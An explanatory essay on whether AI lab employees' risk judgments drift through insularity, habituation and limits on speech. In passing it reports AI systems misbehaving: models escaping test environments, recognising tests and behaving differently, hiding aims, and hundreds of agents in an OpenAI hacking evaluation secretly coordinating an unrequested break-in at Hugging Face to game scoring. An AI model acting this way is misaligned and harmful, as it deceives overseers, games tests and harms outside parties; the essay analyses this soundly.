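A fair test would be to ask lab staff and equally expert outsiders for the probability of specific events, such as a model breaking out of its testing environment in the next six months. Mint noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents of that kind. Insiders should forecast better because they see the models first. If they did no better than the outsiders, or worse, Gao's suspicion would gain a lot of support, though selection could still explain part of the gap.

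Another participant in the discussion thought the labs were probably more distorted than the outside world, but saw no easy way to show it. Lab staff can accuse their critics of bias with about as much confidence, so each side relies on what it already believed. Gao's list carries some weight because he sees the labs from inside and his remarks don't flatter his employer, but it is still one person's view of his colleagues.

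### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Someone in the same discussion posted a warning that Daniel Ellsberg gave to Henry Kissinger. Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did a lot of work for the US military. He later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Ellsberg told Democracy Now! (2002) that he was consulting for Kissinger at the end of 1968, when Kissinger was about to join the Nixon administration. According to the version of the warning on Phawker, Kissinger would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances higher than top secret.

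Ellsberg predicted that once Kissinger was used to reading secret material every day, he would forget that he had ever lacked it and would regard people without it as fools. After two or three years, he would discover that the material left out a great deal, was often inaccurate, and could mislead him as badly as a newspaper could. But by then he would have lost the habit of learning from anyone without a security clearance.

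Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) quotes Ellsberg's warning about the effects of having inside information. The insider keeps wondering whether people would give him the same advice if they knew what he knows. Working that out for every conversation is so exhausting that he stops listening. Because he also has to lie carefully about what he knows, he starts to think of outsiders as people whose beliefs he must manage. He risks becoming "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people however experienced they are. Ellsberg said he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

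By Ellsberg's account, the warning didn't work. After the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, he urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from them, saying the administration now made policy very differently.

In a reply to the post, Gao said the warning matched his own experience very closely. He added that, unfortunately, the vast majority of lab employees had been at a lab for less than two or three years, so they would not yet have reached the stage when Ellsberg's insider sees the limits of his information. Anthropic's staff, for example, grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and its listing in November 2026, so by then over four-fifths had been there for less than two years, although some had come from other labs.

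The comparison has limits. Most people with security clearances see very little secret information, as Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* pointed out in response to an interview with him. The same seems true of some lab staff, who report having little more access to models than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. These employees could still come to dismiss outsiders for not knowing secrets that they haven't seen themselves. Lab secrets also tend to come out sooner. A government can hide its mistakes for decades, but when a company releases a model a few months after testing it, outsiders can find out whether its staff were right.

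The insider is sometimes right to discount advice. A researcher who has seen unpublished results showing that a safety method works should give less weight to an argument that depends on the method failing. But seeing the next model's test scores gives the researcher no reason to discount the criticism that nobody understands why models behave as they do. Ellsberg's insider stops distinguishing between these two kinds of criticism.

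Secrecy can strengthen loyalty too. Ellsberg said in the same interview that the trust an insider receives becomes part of his identity and is hard to sacrifice, so he loses sight of his wider responsibility as a citizen. Secrecy can also silence people without changing what they believe. *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, on Ellsberg's website, says that insiders who know a secret is wrongly kept may still find it very hard to reveal.

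### Pressure towards alarm outside the labs

Gao said that LessWrong, an online forum where people who worry about AI risk have long gathered, also distorts people's thinking, in roughly the opposite direction from the labs. He thought it was very hard to find anywhere without strong distortions, and recommended spending time in both settings and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

A reader objected that this resembles the fallacy of assuming that the truth lies in the middle. Anyone can put himself in the middle by choosing the two extremes. Gao agreed that the middle is not generally the right place to be, and said he would not, for example, split his time between atheists and religious believers. He also said he considered LessWrong much closer to sane than the labs, though it frustrated him that some of its members copy one another. So his concession doesn't mean that the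 two distortions are equal, or that averaging a lab's estimate with its critics' would give the true risk.

Critics of the labs depend on one another much as lab staff do. Transformer reports that in some circles researchers live with, date and talk online almost exclusively to people who share their worries. Much of their funding comes from donors who want to reduce AI risk. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into such work since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. A researcher who decided that the danger was small could lose both friends and funding.

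Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims. The paper warned that concerned researchers may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour, and that most such claims come from a small, close-knit set of authors. It compared these researchers to the scientists who, fifty years ago, saw more language in apes' signing than was there. This argument describes how researchers might go wrong, but doesn't show that any particular warning is false.

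Buck Shlegeris, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, thinks a campaigner's audience adds to the problem. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he contrasts people who seek radical restrictions on AI with people like himself, who try to persuade companies to adopt cheap safety measures. Campaigners mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI and will listen only if something grabs their attention. Shlegeris talks to lab staff, who notice when his argument is weak and often have something to teach him.

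Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, replied that moderates are also under pressure, in their case to sound reasonable to one another. He cited a forecast with a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI, and an old risk estimate of 5% by Joe Carlsmith, who had raised it to double digits by the time he joined Anthropic. Other participants corrected some of Yudkowsky's details and said that a few mistaken moderates did not refute Shlegeris. One worried that Yudkowsky's scorn made sympathetic readers more confident of doom without giving them any new argument, which is how social pressure towards alarm would work.

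### Friends on both sides

Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners at the labs or in their own office. Some of these researchers are supposed to check the labs' work. The founder and several staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, came from the labs themselves. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, but the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. An evaluator who owns no shares in a lab might still lose a friend by publishing a harsh report.

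Shlegeris agrees that moderates can become too friendly towards AI companies, but thinks that the benefit of a well-informed audience is large. He works outside the companies and believes that working inside one carries "substantial risks for your epistemics", meaning how well a person reasons. One reader replied that friendship does more damage than Shlegeris allowed for, because it is harder to see people as doing harm the better you know them and the more time you spend with them. The reader thought this was the main force behind regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee.

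Another reader doubted the benefit itself. Moderates may reason better simply because they ask how a company might cheaply reduce a risk, which is an easier question than how to change the way the world governs AI. An expert audience can catch technical errors in answers to either question, but lab staff will find it hard to notice an assumption they share with their visitor, such as that the company should keep building.

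Neither side offered measurements, and friends can influence each other's views in either direction. An outside researcher who has lunch with lab staff may leave them more worried. But the labs employ many of the field's researchers. One forum participant estimated that they have more than half of its talent, and concluded that their incentives strongly influence how hard the whole field thinks alignment is.

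Belief drift would be harder to detect if lab researchers also influenced their friends outside the labs. Suppose everyone in the field starts with a 20% estimate of the risk, lab researchers drift down to 15%, and their friends outside follow them to 18%. A survey comparing the two groups would find a gap of three percentage points, although the lab researchers had drifted by five.

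## How daily work with AI models changes the sense of danger

Someone who works with AI models every day sees them behave well, or fail harmlessly, thousands of times. Her worry may fade through habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without doing harm. It may also fade because this experience is evidence that the models are safer than she feared. Most of the research that helps distinguish these explanations comes from gambling experiments, spaceflight and nuclear power.

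### Rare losses and small samples

A parent who looks up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The family doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen such a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) used this example to suggest that people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience than when they read about it.

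They tested the idea with 100 students in Israel, who chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes, then chose one to play for real. Twenty-five students from each half answered each of the six problems.

In the problem most like a hazard, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned about them by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

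Much of the gap came from small samples. The typical student pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Recent outcomes also counted for more. The later half of a student's presses predicted 75% of choices, while the earlier half predicted 59%.

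Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the students may have weighed their evidence properly but seen an unlucky sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that unlucky samples are not the whole explanation. For AI risk, sampling alone would be a problem. No living researcher has experienced human extinction, whether the true risk is 1% or 50%, so they are all in the same position as students who never saw the large loss.

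The comparison is imperfect because the students who pressed buttons had no description of the odds, while most worried researchers read the arguments about AI risk before they used a frontier model. The experiment also measured the students' choices, not their estimates of the odds. Students who read the odds seemed to give rare events too much weight, so a lab and its critics could disagree partly because some critics have only read about the danger and fear it too much.

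### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event in which luck prevented a failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) calls this a "chance-dependent" good outcome. Near misses ought to worry people, because they show how a disaster could happen, but *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people tend to treat them as successes. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for the success and the near miss, but significantly different for the failure.

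In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options. They felt safer, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that they had not necessarily lowered their calculated probability of failure. At a lab, a researcher might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% in every survey for five years while becoming more willing to skip a test. This could be as dangerous as belief drift, even though her estimate hasn't changed.

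Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from being reassured by near misses. PsyPost reported an experiment in which 142 pilots read about fictional flights into doubtful weather and judged close calls much like safe landings. Newswise described research in which both members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less flood insurance after a near miss, with some participants choosing none.

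Near misses can also alarm people. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as a disaster avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as a disaster that almost happened. People who see a near miss as resilient take fewer precautions afterwards. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment and staff stop it within the hour, they could conclude that the monitoring works or that the containment doesn't. Both conclusions could be true, but the first would encourage less caution in the next test.

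An organisation's priorities may influence whether staff notice near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), Peter Madsen studied two decades of anomalies on unmanned NASA flights and found that the agency was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when NASA emphasised safety more relative to other goals.

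### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that these seals, called O-rings, were being damaged. Engineers tried fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA therefore came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

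In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She rejected the obvious explanation that managers knew the danger and gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She called the process behind the mistake the normalization of deviance. In her account, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, engineers' analysis of the damage and the success of later flights convinced them that it was safe to fly. They accepted more and more erosion, in "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

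The process worked through formal reviews. Engineers found damage, acknowledged that it might be dangerous, studied it and accepted it, and the shuttle flew. At the next review, they judged new damage against what they had accepted at the last one. As an example with invented figures, suppose engineers decide that a seal can safely lose 10% of its thickness. When a later flight returns with a 15% loss, they find it only slightly worse than the accepted 10%. A few flights later they are accepting 30%, which they would have refused at the start.

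According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan found this culture among the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the boosters. Because they worked so close to the hazard, they knew more about it than anyone else, but they also had more practice in explaining the damage away. When engineers warned that the weather was too cold for the last launch, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

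Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before *Challenger*'s last flight. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance (0.96^24) that all 24 would return safely.

A frontier lab could come to accept known faults in the same way. Suppose a company finds that a model cheats on one test in fifty, decides that this is tolerable, and releases it without trouble. A successor that cheats on one in thirty may then seem only slightly worse than normal. Vaughan's study can't show how often this happens, because she studied NASA after a disaster. Many organisations must have accepted known faults and been right, but such cases are rarely studied.

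### Risk perception among nuclear plant staff

Staff at nuclear power stations work near something that could cause a catastrophe but almost never does. *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* reports a survey of 428 employees at one plant. They considered nuclear plants safer and a serious accident less likely than the general public did. Employees who thought an accident more likely were also less committed to the organisation.

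*Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), which also covers 428 plant workers, links their views on safety most closely to their opinion of top management. Workers who trusted their managers saw the plant as safer. Loyalty may have affected their judgement, or they may have trusted their managers because they had seen them run the plant well, but neither explanation involves habituation.

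A Belgian study comes closer to a test because it separates new employees from experienced ones. *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (Perko, Adam and Stassen, 2015) compared members of the public with and without experience of radiological risks, new employees in the nuclear sector, and people whose work exposed them to radiation. More experience was associated with lower perceived risk. But new employees, like their experienced colleagues, already saw more risk in medical X-rays than in an accident at a nuclear installation. Members of the public without experience saw more risk in the accident.

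If years of uneventful work had produced that ranking, new employees should have ranked the risks as the public did. They may instead have arrived with their view or learned it in training. In *Risk perception and credibility*, Sjöberg warns of the same possible selection effect, in which experts form their view of a risk first and choose their field partly because of it.

All three surveys compare different people at one point in time, so they can't show whether anyone became calmer. They also can't show whose estimate is right. Plant staff know far more than the public about how reactors shut down and what stops a leak, so the public's higher estimate may be wrong.

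### How much smooth operation should reassure

Experience with AI models is a source of knowledge as well as habit, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much calmer it should make someone. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that the technology is catastrophic, meaning that developing it further will end in disaster. So far the models she works with have run smoothly. She thinks this was 95% likely if the technology is catastrophic and 99% likely if it isn't. Her new estimate should be

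(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.190 ÷ 0.982, or about 19%.

She has learned almost nothing from smooth operation, because she expected it either way. If she thinks a catastrophic technology would have had only a 50% chance of running smoothly so far, her estimate falls much further, to 0.100 ÷ 0.892, or about 11%. The table also shows what she should have concluded if something had gone seriously wrong.

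| Chance of smooth operation if the technology is catastrophic | Chance if it is not | Estimate after smooth operation | Estimate after a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 19% | 56% |
| 50% | 99% | 11% | 93% |

A researcher who finds smooth operation very reassuring should be very alarmed by a failure. If her estimate of the risk drops to 11% during the quiet years and barely changes when something breaks, she has not been following the evidence.

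Daily work also makes it tempting to count one piece of evidence many times. If the researcher in the first row repeated her calculation every month for two years, treating each smooth month as new evidence, her estimate would fall from 20% to about 8.5%. That would be correct if each month were a new chance for the danger to appear. If the danger will appear only in much more capable models, 24 smooth months are little more evidence than one, and her estimate should still be about 19%.

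The figures therefore depend on how much we can learn from today's models about far more capable ones. An optimist can say that future models will probably come from similar training methods, and that a tendency to deceive or disobey would first appear in a clumsy form that people could catch. On that view, several years of manageable failures are real evidence, and 50% might be reasonable. A pessimist can reply that a model too weak to escape human control has nothing to gain by trying, so we would expect good behaviour today whether the technology is safe or dangerous. The optimist's case is stronger for faults that appear gradually than for behaviour that would benefit a model only once it is powerful.

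Evidence that models can recognise tests further weakens the optimist's case. If a dangerous model would behave well whenever it detected a test, good results are likely whether or not the model is dangerous. A researcher who lowered her estimate of the danger from 20% to 11% because tests went smoothly, and who now thinks a dangerous model would have passed them 95% of the time, should return to about 19%. Her estimate rises even though nothing new has gone wrong, because the tests were weaker evidence of safety than she had thought.

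### Staff who grew more alarmed at work

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, NDTV reported his warning that today's models can already detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour because of it. He said this came up every day in his job. If people habituate to problems they meet daily, this one should have stopped bothering him. It evidently still bothered him, but he may be unusual, since colleagues who got used to it had no reason to issue a public statement.

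Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, resigned in the same month. According to Asianet Newsable, he said that AI development had accelerated dramatically since he entered the field in early 2022, and that AI "has the potential to kill us all". He cited AI agents that had solved difficult mathematical problems, and thought capabilities were improving much faster than alignment research. He called current understanding of how to train systems whose goals match people's "extremely rudimentary".

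Both men tie their concern to events during their time at labs. But neither report gives the man's risk estimate from when he joined, so the reports don't show whether either man's estimate changed, or by how much. Chughtai chose to work on safety, so he may have been very worried from the start.

Interviews suggest that lab researchers as a group also take rapid progress seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, and four others had done so before. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

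Lab researchers may have taken explosive growth more seriously than academics because they had seen things in unreleased models that academics hadn't. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, or have absorbed their employers' optimism about the product. Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, so the difference could also reflect who agreed to talk. And expecting explosive growth isn't the same as expecting catastrophe. But if daily work simply made the technology seem ordinary, it would be odd for lab researchers to take explosive growth more seriously than academics do.

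Researchers who are alarmed by their work can also misjudge the danger. A researcher who spends every day trying to make models misbehave will see far more misbehaviour than the models' users do, and could overestimate how common it is. Students in the study by Hertwig and colleagues gave extra weight to recent outcomes, which suggests that someone who has just seen a frightening failure may react too strongly, then calm down too much as time passes.

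### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

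This was a real break-in that came close to being something worse, and it supports either of the readings Dillon describes. A reassured employee could say that the agents were pursuing test scores, not power, and that people found out and stopped them. An alarmed one could say that hundreds of agents worked together on a crime nobody had asked for, using a channel nobody had meant them to have.

Chughtai took the alarming view of the incident, citing it as evidence of how quickly capabilities were advancing. Coxon thought the incident had made an agreement to slow down more realistic. This is a judgment about politics, and he could have reached it without changing his risk estimate.

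How far the incident should have changed someone's estimate of the danger depends on what she expected beforehand. A researcher who saw a 20% chance that the technology is catastrophic, and thought such an attack five times more likely if it is, should have raised her estimate to about 56%. If she had long expected agents to attack outside systems for a test score, and thought this only one and a half times more likely with a catastrophic technology, she should have raised it to about 27%. She could then reasonably stay fairly calm, but only if she really had expected such an attack, which a forecast written down in June would show.

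### Patterns that would separate habituation from learning

Suppose two researchers each join a lab with a risk estimate of 20% and are at 12% two years later. One researcher's estimate fell by about a third of a percentage point every month, whatever happened that month. The other's stayed at 20% until a new method exposed hidden aims in a model she had thought safe to release, and the team removed them. Her estimate then fell to 9%, and rose to 12% after the attack on Hugging Face. The steady decline looks like habituation, whereas the second researcher seems to have learned from events.

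A gradual decline in worry doesn't show whether the cause is familiarity or learning, since good evidence can also arrive a little at a time. Comparing researchers with other staff would help. If the cause is learning, researchers who see safety results should change their estimates more than colleagues in finance or recruitment who see the same products but not the results. If everyone's worry fades at about the same rate, familiarity is a better explanation, although colleagues' influence could produce the same pattern.

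Learning should also be specific to the risk studied. An experiment that shows how to stop models from helping with cyberattacks is a reason to worry less about cyberattacks, but not about a future model that hides its aims. A researcher who studies only the first risk but grows calmer about both has probably got used to working with AI. Her sense of danger can fall while her stated probability stays the same, so her decisions matter as well as her estimate. If she still says 20% but now approves releases she would have delayed when she joined, without new evidence that they are safe, that also suggests habituation.

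Insiders and outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack at about the same time, so a public shock like this allows their reactions to be compared. A lab could have asked its staff for confidential estimates of AI risk in June, late August and December. If staff had become habituated to the danger, long-serving employees would probably react less than equally informed recruits, or everyone's estimates would rise and then fall back by December without any reassuring news. If staff were learning from evidence, their estimates should stay raised until someone could point to a repaired weakness or a better explanation of what the agents had done.

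## What lab staff say in public, and what limits it

A researcher who wrote openly about AI risk before joining a frontier lab may write less about it afterwards, and sound calmer when she does, even if her risk estimate stays the same. Readers could easily mistake this change in her writing for belief drift. The company may review what she publishes, much of what she knows is confidential, she has less free time, and she may worry about her standing with her managers. She may also hold back because journalists would report her opinion as the company's.

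### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views under social pressure. An engineer who tells her team that she isn't worried about AI, when she privately thinks it could well kill everyone, is doing something similar. A colleague who stays silent when the subject comes up is not lying, but the team learns just as little about what he thinks.

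Kuran used the idea to explain why public opinion can look settled for years and then change suddenly. People differ in how many others must speak before they will. Suppose a lab has ten worried researchers. The first will speak out whatever happens, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the second researcher is slightly more timid and waits for two people. The first speaks and nobody follows. All ten are as worried as before, but outsiders hear from only one of them and may take that person for an eccentric.

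After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that his warning was "what we’ve all been saying", except that it was now public, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed the warning, some of them in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some staff began urging executives to pause development.

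They may also have become more frightened. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many of the same people in July, and the investor Roy Bahat told The Irish Times that researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". A wave of public statements can come from new fear, old fear that has become safer to express, or both.

Social pressure can also make a group sound more worried than it is. In a group chat where everyone else dreads superintelligence, someone who puts the risk at 1% may say nothing, so a claim that "we've all been saying" it is dangerous could be an exaggeration.

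### Who gives permission to speak

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said in an online discussion that employees at a large company can usually talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only while the company trusts them not to cause an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast, and hosts have a reason to cooperate because they usually want to interview other people from the same lab.

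He thought a researcher who kept telling interviewers that the whole world should stop building AI would probably lose permission to give interviews, and would risk her job only if she continued after being told to stop. Companies object much less to a provocative social media post, even one that spreads widely.

Within these limits he tries to say only true things, and he avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. Jargon helps, because a headline about "self exfiltration" is duller than one about a model escaping from its data centre. He accepted that anyone who assumed he was saying everything he thought might draw the wrong conclusions. A lab researcher can therefore say nothing false in an interview and still leave listeners thinking she is much less worried about AI risk than she is.

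A critic of the labs thought researchers conceded too much by keeping quiet. In his view, the public presence of alignment researchers reassures people that the race is under control, so a researcher who would rather everyone stopped should be able to say so in passing. Several elected officials had told him they found it telling that the labs never said this.

The DeepMind researcher replied that interviews were a small part of his work. He worried that managers who came to see safety researchers as troublemakers would stop listening to them about how to build the systems. He preferred to argue inside the company, for instance in a widely shared memo. That is a reasonable way to influence a lab, but outsiders never see the memo and will underestimate how worried its author is.

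Some of the fear does not come from a specific rule. Another participant recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he worked at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind. Even during a period when he hardly cared whether he left OpenAI, he was scared of doing anything that might get him fired. Looking back, he often couldn't identify anything concrete that had been worth fearing.

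### The terms Carlsmith negotiated

Joe Carlsmith was writing publicly about AI risk before he joined Anthropic in November 2025, and he agreed with the company on terms for his writing before he started. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there, such as an essay on the design of Claude's character. He can write on other subjects, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications team informally updated about his planned writing on AI.

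These terms evidently allow strong statements. His post announcing them, which he had shown to Anthropic's communications staff, also said the company had a serious chance of causing or playing an important part in human extinction or disempowerment.

Carlsmith expected other difficulties that no contract could remove. Social pressure might affect what he wrote, readers might treat him as a company man, some information would be confidential, and he would be busy. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted.

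The informal updates could have more effect than they seem to, because a writer who knows that the communications team will hear about an essay in advance may tone it down before anyone objects. Carlsmith also said that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it, so readers can't infer from his silence about a decision that he approves of it. He was a well-known philosopher whom the company wanted to hire, and a newly graduated engineer would probably find it harder to get the same terms.

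### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract limiting what they could say about the company. The Vox journalist who revealed it wrote that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the contract existed would break it (her account appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Former researchers who had signed couldn't explain why they no longer discussed OpenAI, so outsiders might have assumed they had no complaints.

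Departing OpenAI staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep equity they had already earned, according to a termination letter that Hasnain quotes from Vox's reporting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about it, though Vox had obtained company documents with his and Kwon's signatures that complicated their explanations.

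OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat to do so could work without being carried out. Someone with $2 million of vested units who saw a 5% chance of losing them would have faced an expected loss of $100,000 by refusing to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worried about AI risk, did refuse. Futurism reported that he said he had to give up equity that was probably worth a huge sum.

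On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that it stopped each side from criticising the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees, so some remained bound.

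*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. When it appeared, only five had publicly said they had been released. Some of the former employees it listed, including the head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, had moved into jobs assessing AI safety or advising on policy. Because the list covers people who may have been asked to sign, it can't establish who signed or whether anyone changed what they said as a result. Still, a former OpenAI employee's silence from 2019 to 2024 is very weak evidence of what that person believed.

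### Clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used non-disparagement agreements too, but it paid people to sign them and did not threaten their shares. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda recalled signing one when he left in mid-2022 after six months there. He received cash and had to keep the agreement secret. He had no equity to lose. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money. When the agreements became public, he asked Anthropic to release him from his, and it did.

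McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the company had included these terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had later decided that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 2024. Anyone who had agreed to them could now say so, but the company would still honour its existing obligations, for example in mutual agreements.

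An offer of cash is fairer than a threat to confiscate pay, because a person who declines it is no worse off than before. But while they last, both make it about equally hard to learn what former staff think.

Google DeepMind's clause became public only in autumn 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, published a term from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it "forbids any criticism forever". Some staff in Britain then found the same term in their own contracts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

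A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google has also stopped applying it to new recruits after they leave, but it hasn't amended existing contracts. A London researcher who wants to criticise Google after resigning must therefore rely on a promise that contradicts her contract. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought its purpose was to intimidate people, which it could do without ever reaching a court.

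### What whistleblower law protects

In Britain, under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer is void if it would prevent a protected disclosure. To be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a danger to health and safety, or another failure listed in the Act.

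Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* explains that American federal rules forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, both require whistleblower protections. These newer laws respond to a weakness in the older ones, which mostly protect people who report illegal acts, even though a lab can take a reckless risk without breaking any law.

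All of these laws are better suited to reports of information, such as an evaluator's discovery that her lab hid a failed safety test, than to opinions. A researcher who said on a podcast that he thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone might struggle to claim any of these protections if his manager objected, because his statement is a forecast. Most of what researchers say publicly about AI risk consists of similar forecasts and judgements.

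OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if it proves unsubstantiated, and allows staff to report to government agencies. Earlier that year, whistleblowers had complained that OpenAI's contracts discouraged such reports, in part by requiring the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities. Staff can also use an anonymous hotline, but OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in a legally protected disclosure. OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for labs to publish such policies, called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

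Nine months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denied the allegations and said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

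Without the evidence behind the dismissals, outsiders can't tell who is right. The three also warned that their treatment was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. This is plausible whichever account is true, because safety researchers often need to talk to people at other organisations. If they can't tell which conversations might get them fired, the simplest precaution is to have fewer of them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the firings show the danger of relying on labs to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he isn't neutral either.

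### Three open letters

Growing numbers of lab staff have protested publicly against the limits on their speech and the dangers of the technology, but the three main letters asked for very different things.

| Letter | Signers from the labs | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees, six of them anonymous | Freedom to criticise the companies and warn about risks without retaliation |
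| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among many outside signers | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 employees by September 2026 | American support for an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development |

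The *Right to Warn* signers asked labs to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They also asked for an end to retaliation and for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets, according to TechRepublic. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, which is some evidence that they had reason to ask for these protections.

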